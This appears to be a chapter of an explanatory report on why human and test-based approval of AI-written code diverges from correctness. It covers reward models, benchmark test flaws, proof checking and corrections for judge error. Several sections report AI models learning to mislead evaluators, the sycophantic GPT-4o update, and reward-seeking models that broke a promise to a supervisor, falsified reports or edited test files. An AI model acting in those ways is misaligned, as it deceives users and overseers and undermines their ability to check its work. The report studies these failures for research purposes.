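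The votes themselves favoured length only slightly, with the longer answer getting more upvotes in 59.6% of pairs. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and the AI judges rated them better. A known bias like this is fairly easy to remove, but balancing the pairs by security would require someone to check each answer's security first.

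These early experiments used models that are now long out of date. For *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. The team found that the models at first relied on length more than the voters did. Early in training, a model predicted the vote correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. With more training, the 57% figure rose while the 82% figure stayed about the same.

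Wang and colleagues also tested whether models trained on votes could tell correct answers from wrong ones. A medium-sized model trained on 800,000 pairs chose the correct answer 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, averaged over five tests that included mathematics and Python. With more votes, the largest model kept improving on every test of this kind, while the smallest improved on none. This suggests that votes contain some information about correctness, at least the kind that ordinary tests measure, but that a model has to be large enough to learn it. The tests did not cover security, so a model could do well on them and still prefer the certificate code.

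The Qwen team used votes much as Anthropic had, training a reward model on them before training it on other comparisons. With 7,000 further comparisons, training on votes first raised the largest model's accuracy at recognising correct Python programs from 70.5% to 78.8%. With 800,000, it made almost no difference (82.3% versus 82.4%). The team also used the vote-trained model in its own RLHF and reported gains of 4% to 8% in its internal evaluations. For code, developers now also train extensively with automated tests as the reward, so votes are one of several sources of training data.

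### Why training widens the gap

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. Judges approve 45 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. The developers then train the model to get more approval. It still gives 50 correct answers, but it replaces 25 wrong answers that the judges would have rejected with wrong answers that they approve.

| | Before training | After training |
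|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% |
| Approved answers | 60% | 85% |
| False approval rate | 30% | 80% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 25% | 47% |
| Share of all judgements that are mistaken | 20% | 45% |

Developers who tracked only approval would see an improvement of 25 percentage points. The errors are now harder for the judges to spot, though the judges have not become careless.

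Approval could also have risen because the model got better. If the judges had kept approving correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, correctness would have had to rise from 50% to about 92% for approval to reach 85%. Training rewards the model whether it replaces a rejected answer with a correct one or with a more convincing wrong one. Which of these happens depends largely on what the model can already produce.

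We can make this more precise. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its original behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(*r*/λ),

where *r* is the answer's reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that judges give every approved answer a reward of 1 and every rejected answer 0, and that λ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the weight of every approved answer by e⁵, or about 148, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%.

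| | Hard question, before | Hard question, after | Easy question, before | Easy question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 18% | 50% | 92% |
| Wrong but convincing | 4% | 71% | 4% | 7% |
| Obviously wrong | 95% | 11% | 46% | 1% |

On the hard question, the gap between approval and correctness grows from 4 percentage points to 71. The model started with four convincing wrong answers for every correct one, and training preserves that ratio because the judges reward both equally. On the easy question, the same training makes the model much more reliable. But most of its remaining errors are convincing, so the false approval rate rises there too, from 8% to about 93%.

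The calculation assumes that the judges' habits don't change and that they like correct answers and convincing wrong answers equally. If they slightly prefer the wrong ones, perhaps because those sound more confident, the ratio also gets worse.

### Training a model to pass the judges' tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). One of their two tasks used contest programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

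The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, defined as the two that the most programs from the original model had passed. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

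Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the model's training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs from after training, but the share of programs that were correct barely changed. The students' error rate in judging them rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs they wrongly approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

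The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they do not seem to have put in less effort. But the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's passed all three to five tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet it was easier to reject because the error was in a short, clearly separated function. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer such functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

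Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after the training, but the average increase was only just significant (p = 0.049), and a larger group would have made the result more reliable. The increase is the important finding, because the 47.9% isn't unusually high. The judges in the previous section missed at least half of the errors even without any training aimed at fooling them.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model with the full set of tests as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the two simplest tests. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, not RLHF in general. A full set of tests can still contain mistakes, but it leaves the model fewer ways to be rewarded for a wrong program.

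### Could the model have found the right answer?

In the second task, reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The researchers trained one version with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments.

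| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The false approval rate rose even more here than in programming, but these results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the trained model almost always gave the same letter, whatever the question, and that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they did not in 86–88% of cases. The reward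 model's input did not include the story at all, so its scores could reflect how good an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

Nearly every question had become a hard one, in the sense used in the earlier calculation. The model usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the model had little left to learn except how to write more persuasively.

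Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. In this corrected run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. The reward model still predicted people's preferences rather than correctness, but its input now included the evidence needed to distinguish the two answers.

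One of their own results complicates the explanation. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in their copy of the original set-up. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy must also have depended on something else, such as the older language model. They also counted only a fall in accuracy as a sign that the model was exploiting the reward. In the example of 100 answers, accuracy stays at 50% while the false approval rate rises from 30% to 80%, so by their criterion the model would not be exploiting the reward.

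They did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming training, so we don't know how convincing the corrected model's errors were. It was still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors could be harder to spot than the original ones, as in the easy question above.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that real judges often lack the time to check a long text and that training software commonly cuts off inputs. The first point is a reasonable defence of a weak reward model, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But people can search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Human judges' time limits also don't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the training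 as standard practice.

The programming result is more reliable because the reward came from running the programs, not from a reward model that lacked the evidence. The code did cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the evaluators. But correctness improved when the researchers rewarded the model for passing all the tests, which suggests that the cuts did not prevent it from learning to write correct programs.

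The programming experiment is therefore moderately good evidence that training on a weak check makes errors harder for people to detect, though it involved one small model and ten evaluators. The reading experiment supports the narrower claim that training teaches a model to persuade when neither it nor the reward model has the information to answer correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

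### Thumbs up for flattery

The clearest case from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

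According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

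OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people too much. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called the release the wrong decision.

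OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed, so we can't say that the thumbs-up reward caused the problem on its own. Excessive flattery is easier to notice than a silent defect in code, yet OpenAI acted only after a full release. If the same reward had made the model's programs slightly less secure, users might have kept approving them for years, as they did with the certificate code.

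### Do models learn what their grader wants?

A model can exploit a flawed reward without any information about who or what is judging it, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. A model could instead learn to predict what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards, and act accordingly. Such a model is hard to tell apart from one that follows its developers' intentions, because the two behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

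*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example.

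Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task.

| | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Late in training, they were about 68 times as high. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

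Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better by setting different parties' preferences against each other on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones. Behavior changed much less between versions when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, although the trend was weak or mixed on some of the tasks.

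The researchers ran the same style test on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for rewards by editing the files that contained its tests. When the documents changed which style the grader preferred, the model's use of that style changed by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the model seems to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

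The o3 results come from a single training run, and the versions in the study had no safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that the public used. The grader in the documents was also an automated program that scores code, not a crowd of voters. Whether training on human approval has the same effect is still unknown, but if it does, correcting the judges' mistakes one at a time may not be enough. Højmark and colleagues suggest that when developers penalise such a model for bad behaviour, it may learn only what the grader rewards in that situation. A model trained this way could stop making the errors its judges have learned to catch but keep making the ones they miss.

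## When tests and experts disagree, which is right?

Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, so whenever a human evaluator and the tests disagreed, the evaluator was wrong by definition. That works fairly well for contest problems, which specify exactly what a program should output. Everyday programming tasks are vaguer. A bug report may be only a few sentences long, and the tests that come with the fix reflect how one programmer understood the report.

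### Would a maintainer merge the code?

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of AI coding ability, consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a real issue report and the project's code from that time, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. An automated grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. In March 2026, researchers published a study comparing the grader's results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge into a project.

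Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the tasks, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed the changes much as they would in real life, and nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each one.

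The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that were already part of their projects. The adjustment assumes that they also accept 68% of the AI-written changes that deserve merging. If they accepted 34 of 100 AI-written changes, for example, we would estimate that 34/0.68, or 50, deserved merging. Without the adjustment, we would count 66 failures instead of 50.

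This calculation assumes that maintainers never accept undeserving changes. If they accepted 10% of them, the same 34 acceptances would imply only about 41 deserving changes. The 68% also comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which could put the 50 in the example anywhere from 42 to 62. "About half" is therefore a rough figure, but even at the top of that range, maintainers would turn down many changes that pass the tests.

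Maintainers gave a main reason for each change they rejected. Some changes had bugs or did not solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke code elsewhere in the project. The tests had missed these faults. Other changes worked, as the test results indicated, but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in the changes that passed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

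The researchers do not conclude that models are unable to write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a maintainer comments on it, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest models tested are also more than a year old. The researchers are confident that test scores overstated how useful those models were. For example, they estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when tests judge the work, but only about 8 minutes when maintainers do. They are much less sure whether the gap is widening. Maintainers' scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and no longer significant among models that were the best of their time.

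### Tests that reject correct code

People who build collections of coding tasks usually include a task after checking that its tests fail on the original code and pass on the human repair. These checks don't show whether the tests would reject a different correct repair or accept a wrong one. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 tasks for training AI models.

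Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the tests and flagged any requirement that a programmer could not have known from the report or the code. An AI agent then wrote an alternative repair that followed the report but differed on that point, and ran the tests on it. The audit counted an error only if the tests rejected a repair that the models considered reasonable. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had such an error. The share falls to 48% if we count only errors that both models upheld.

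One report was a request for pandas, a data-handling library, to warn users about a feature due for removal. It included no suggested wording, but the test required the exact sentence that the original programmer had written. In one batch, a model made eight attempts, all of which added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because they worded the warning differently.

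Two of the researchers judged a sample of the requirements without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of the 45 flagged requirements in the sample, both agreed that neither the report nor the code settled the matter. Of the 30 requirements that the models had not flagged, one researcher judged three to be unsettled and the other judged one. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high, but the problem is clearly common.

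The maintainers' study found far fewer wrongful rejections. In an extra check of changes that had failed the tests, the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of 27 tasks. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and the 27 tasks were not a random sample. The two studies also measured different things, since Zhang and colleagues looked for any reasonable repair that the tests would reject, while the maintainers saw only repairs that models had written.

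When a model never solves a task, the task's test is especially suspect. Zhang and colleagues gave a small model eight attempts at each task. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Someone who saw only the scores would think the unsolved tasks were the hardest.

### Tests that accept wrong code

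Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,854 different changes that had passed the tests, and judged 26.1% of them wrong. They counted a change as wrong only if both AI models classified it as wrong and a script gave the same result with the original code and the human repair, but a different result with the AI-written change. That difference proves that the AI-written change altered something that had worked before. For instance, one change to pandas passed every test but ignored an existing option called "into".

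This method finds only damage to existing behaviour, so it misses incomplete repairs. The two models could not agree that a further 37.3% of the changes were correct. If the confirmed cases are right, the true share of wrong changes could be anywhere from about 26% to 63%. When the two researchers judged 15 of the confirmed cases, one called 10 wrong and the other 12. They may have missed the altered behaviour in the rest, or noticed it and thought it harmless. The scripts prove that the behaviour changed, but people can still disagree about whether a change matters.

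Errors in tests affect models trained with those tests. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model separately on 512 original tasks and 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks, averaged over three runs. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong changes made no detectable difference. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong changes, so the scores could not have shown whether the model had learned to make fewer of them.

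OpenAI has had to change its mind about benchmarks for similar reasons. In February 2026 it reported that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability meaningfully, and it recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

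Some broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, some had misleading instructions, and others had tests that let incomplete work pass. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3% of the total. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these presumably had tests that were too lax, while for others the model may have guessed the missing details or learned them from seeing the original code in training.

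### Tests written by AI models

Human programmers wrote the tests in these benchmarks for their own projects. Developers who need many more tasks often have an AI model write both the programs and the tests. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) took 200 Python programs that had passed AI-written tests and 100 that had failed. Junior programmers assessed the tests and wrote more of their own. Two senior programmers then corrected and extended these tests.

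The AI-written tests and the experts' tests agreed little more often than chance (kappa = 0.07). Of the programs that failed the AI-written tests, 49% passed the junior programmers' tests. Only 21% of the AI-written test sets were correct and complete, while 53.6% were correct but incomplete.

The junior and senior programmers' tests agreed much better (0.77), but the senior programmers had started from the juniors' work, so two independent groups would probably have agreed less. DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, wrote the AI tests using the simplest of three sets of instructions. Today's models may write much better tests, but the study is a good reason to check before treating their test results as ground truth.

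More tests don't necessarily help. If each test has an independent 10% chance of checking for a wrong result, a correct program passes one test 90% of the time but passes all four of a set only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Gureja and colleagues found that requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one improved the model they trained on those programs by 3 percentage points, but requiring more than two made it worse, because the stricter filter removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems. The tests were still worth using, since a model trained on solutions that had passed scored 3 points higher than one trained on failed solutions to the same problems.

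Another option is to give some tests more weight than others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, treat each test as a voter and define its usefulness as

δ = α − β,

where α is the share of correct programs that pass the test and β is the share of wrong programs that pass it. These are the test's true and false approval rates. A test that every program passes has a δ of zero, however sound it is, while a test with a mistake in it can still be useful if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones.

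Nobody knows α or β in advance, because that would require knowing which programs are correct. Sun and colleagues set one test aside, rank the programs by the remaining tests, and check whether the programs that pass that test rank higher than those that fail it. They repeat this for every test and give more weight to the tests whose results fit the ranking. On 164 short programming problems, the top-ranked program was correct 84.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when every test counted equally. GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and tests, so the size of the gain may differ with current models.

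The method has the same weakness as a majority vote. It assumes that test results are independent of one another among correct programs, and also among wrong ones. If most of the tests are based on the same misreading of the task, the method will favour programs based on that misreading and discount the correct test.

### Code that works but is insecure

Gaps in tests are especially dangerous for security because ordinary tests check whether a program does what it should, while attackers look for ways to make it do what it shouldn't. To catch flaws like the one in the certificate code, a benchmark has to include both ordinary tests and attacks on each program, and count how many programs pass both.

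Suppose 80 of 100 programs pass the ordinary tests and 50 of those also withstand the attacks. The usual score would be 80%, although 30 of those 80 programs are insecure. Averaging the attacks in with the other tests doesn't solve this. With 19 ordinary tests and one forged certificate, the certificate code would score 95% despite accepting the forgery. A program has to be required to reject the forged certificate before it can score at all, and even then a pass shows only that it resists the attacks somebody thought to include.

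### Scoring code by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, applies the idea of a compulsory condition to code quality in general. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version, in which the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover whether the change works, damages anything else, is clean, and follows the project's conventions.

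Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the current version, came out in October. A change's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainer would treat as a reason to block it. The table shows the scores at launch.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
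| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The best published score is now 49.1%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). An acceptable change can lose points on minor criteria, so this score is not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. The share with no blocking fault is probably higher.

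The six models scored within 8 points of each other on the older version and span 22 points on the new one. Stricter criteria may explain part of this, but the tasks also became bigger. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than before, and Cognition added new kinds of work, including security repairs. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in scores comes from the stricter criteria.

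Written criteria have the advantage of being the same for every model, whereas a maintainer's mood or memory can affect a live review. But the criteria still reflect the judgement of particular people. In the study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, so another maintainer of the same project might well have written different criteria.

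### When a proof checker corrects the experts

In mathematics, a machine recently found faults that experts had overlooked for decades. The case concerns groups, which are collections of symmetries such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. Every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved this result, known as the classification of finite simple groups, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

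*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the theorem's proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. It also exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but in 34 places the team had to resolve a more noteworthy problem.

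The most substantial of these concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that no group is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof published in 1986 relied on a false assertion, to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem itself is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof, so the experts had accepted a flawed proof of a theorem they were right to believe.

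A human reader of a long proof has to trust that hundreds of earlier results establish what later authors need. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, went through every logical step. A person can easily miss a condition that was dropped on one page and needed on another, but Lean will not accept the proof without it.

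People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

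The statement of the classification is much harder to read, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works. If they had left out one of the 26 sporadic groups, the claim that the list is complete would have been false and could not have been proved. An overly broad definition would be harder to detect this way, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

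A Lean proof can also be sound but cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. In around 38 of those papers, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

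### How to read a disagreement

When a test and an expert disagree, it helps to check first whether they assessed the same property. A test can correctly pass a change that a maintainer correctly rejects for its style. Anyone who needs code that works and is easy to maintain has to check for both.

If the test and the expert did judge the same property, the next step is to compare what each could check. The pandas test could only compare the warning with one particular sentence. A person who read the report could see that nobody had asked for that sentence, so the person's verdict is better. For the 1986 proof, Lean's verdict is better because Lean checked every step and the readers had not.

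Someone often has to produce the evidence that would settle the disagreement. A maintainer who thinks a change breaks other code should try to find an input that worked before and now fails. If one turns up, the tests were incomplete, and adding it to them will catch the same fault next time. If the maintainer can't find one, the objection may still be right, but it is unproven for now. When a test rejects a change that looks correct, the maintainer should check whether the task states the requirement being tested, because a test that enforces an unstated requirement is at fault.

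## How can checkable answers measure the error in approval?

No one verifies most of the answers that people approve. A company might collect judgements of 10,000 programs but have time to check only 200 of them. Those 200 can still help it estimate how many of the 10,000 are correct, because they show how often its judges approve a correct program and how often they approve an incorrect one.

### Correcting an approval rate

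The company first needs a set of answers with labels it trusts, some correct and some wrong. It mixes these into the judges' ordinary work without marking them, since people who recognise a test may take more care than usual. The share of the planted correct answers that the judges approve is an estimate of their true approval rate, *s*. The share of the planted wrong answers that they approve is an estimate of their false approval rate, *f*. (These are the *T* and *F* of the first section.)

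If a share *p* of the ordinary answers is correct, the judges will approve a share

*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

of them. The company knows *a* and has estimates of *s* and *f*, so it can solve for *p*:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges, and it works the same way for human judges.

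Suppose the judges approve 75% of the ordinary answers, 90% of the planted correct ones and 40% of the planted wrong ones. Then *p*, the share of ordinary answers that are correct, is (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 70%, and 84% of the approved ordinary answers are correct (0.70 × 0.90 / 0.75). If the judges instead approve 65% of the planted wrong answers and the other two rates stay the same, only 40% of the ordinary answers are correct, and only 48% of the approved ones, even though the approval rate is still 75%.

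The raw approval rate can also be too low. With the first pair of rates, it overstates correctness when fewer than 80% of the answers are correct. Above 80%, the correct answers that the judges reject outnumber the wrong ones they approve, so the approval rate understates correctness.

The planted set doesn't need the same mix of correct and wrong answers as the real work, because *s* depends only on the correct ones and *f* only on the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half of the real answers were correct and the proportion of correct answers in the planted set ranged from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed accurate across that range, while the alternatives they tried did not.

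The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the model raised approval by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, because the new errors were more convincing. Suppose a company had measured its judges beforehand and found a 50-point gap between their approval rates for correct answers (*s*) and wrong answers (*f*). The formula would then wrongly give a 29-point rise in correctness. The company would have to plant wrong answers from the newly trained model to find out that *f* had gone up.

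The same mistake can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Measuring a judge's rates on one model and using them for both halves the labelling, but in one comparison it led to a confident conclusion in favour of the worse model.

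### When the two rates come close together

Since *s* and *f* are estimates, the corrected figure has a margin of error, which comes from three sources. For *n* ordinary answers, *m*<sub>w</sub> planted wrong ones and *m*<sub>c</sub> planted correct ones, its variance is approximately

[ *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>w</sub> + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>c</sub> ] / (*s* − *f*)².

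Because of the division by (*s* − *f*)², halving the difference between *s* and *f* doubles the margin of error, other things being equal. The table assumes 1,000 ordinary answers, 100 planted answers of each kind, *s* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.75.

| False approval rate | Corrected share of correct answers | 95% margin of error | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% | ±11 points | 84% |
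| 0.65 | 40% | ±27 points | 48% |
| 0.70 | 25% | ±37 points | 30% |

If *s* and *f* are equal, approval is no evidence of correctness, and the formula divides by zero. When the rates are close, collecting more approvals hardly helps. With a million ordinary answers instead of 1,000, the margin in the second row would shrink only from 27 points to 24, because most of the uncertainty comes from *f*.

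The company could instead ignore the judges and check 200 of the ordinary answers, picked at random. In the first two rows, that would give a margin of about 6 or 7 points, better than the correction achieves with the same number of checked answers. Lee and colleagues found that for the correction to do better, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers needs *s* above about 85% and *f* below about 15%, even if it can assess an unlimited number of answers for free. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this standard, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

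The judges in the earlier programming experiments fell far short of this standard. Measuring their *s* and *f* is still useful for deciding how much to trust an approval, but it is a poor way to reduce the amount of checking. The correction is better suited to a task like the one in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its *s* was 0.87 and its *f* was 0.03. The researchers could then apply it to 65,704 pairs, which were too many for people to read.

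### How much polish outweighs an error?

People who compare two outputs don't approve or reject either one, so they have no false approval rate in the simple sense. We can instead estimate how strongly correctness affects their choice. The reward-model formula from the first section turns the difference between two numbers into the probability of a preference. Replace that difference with

*β*<sub>c</sub> × (difference in correctness) + *β*<sub>s</sub> × (difference in style),

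and fit the two weights to people's votes. On programming tasks, correctness can be 1 if the program passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The ratio *β*<sub>c</sub>/*β*<sub>s</sub> is then the amount of extra style that makes a wrong answer as attractive as a correct one.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a more detailed model of this kind to 115,396 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They gave each answer an accuracy score from 0 to 10 and measured 13 features of style, such as length, tables and emoji. Among otherwise identical answers, people chose one scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. They chose the longer answer 60% of the time when the lengths differed by one standard deviation.

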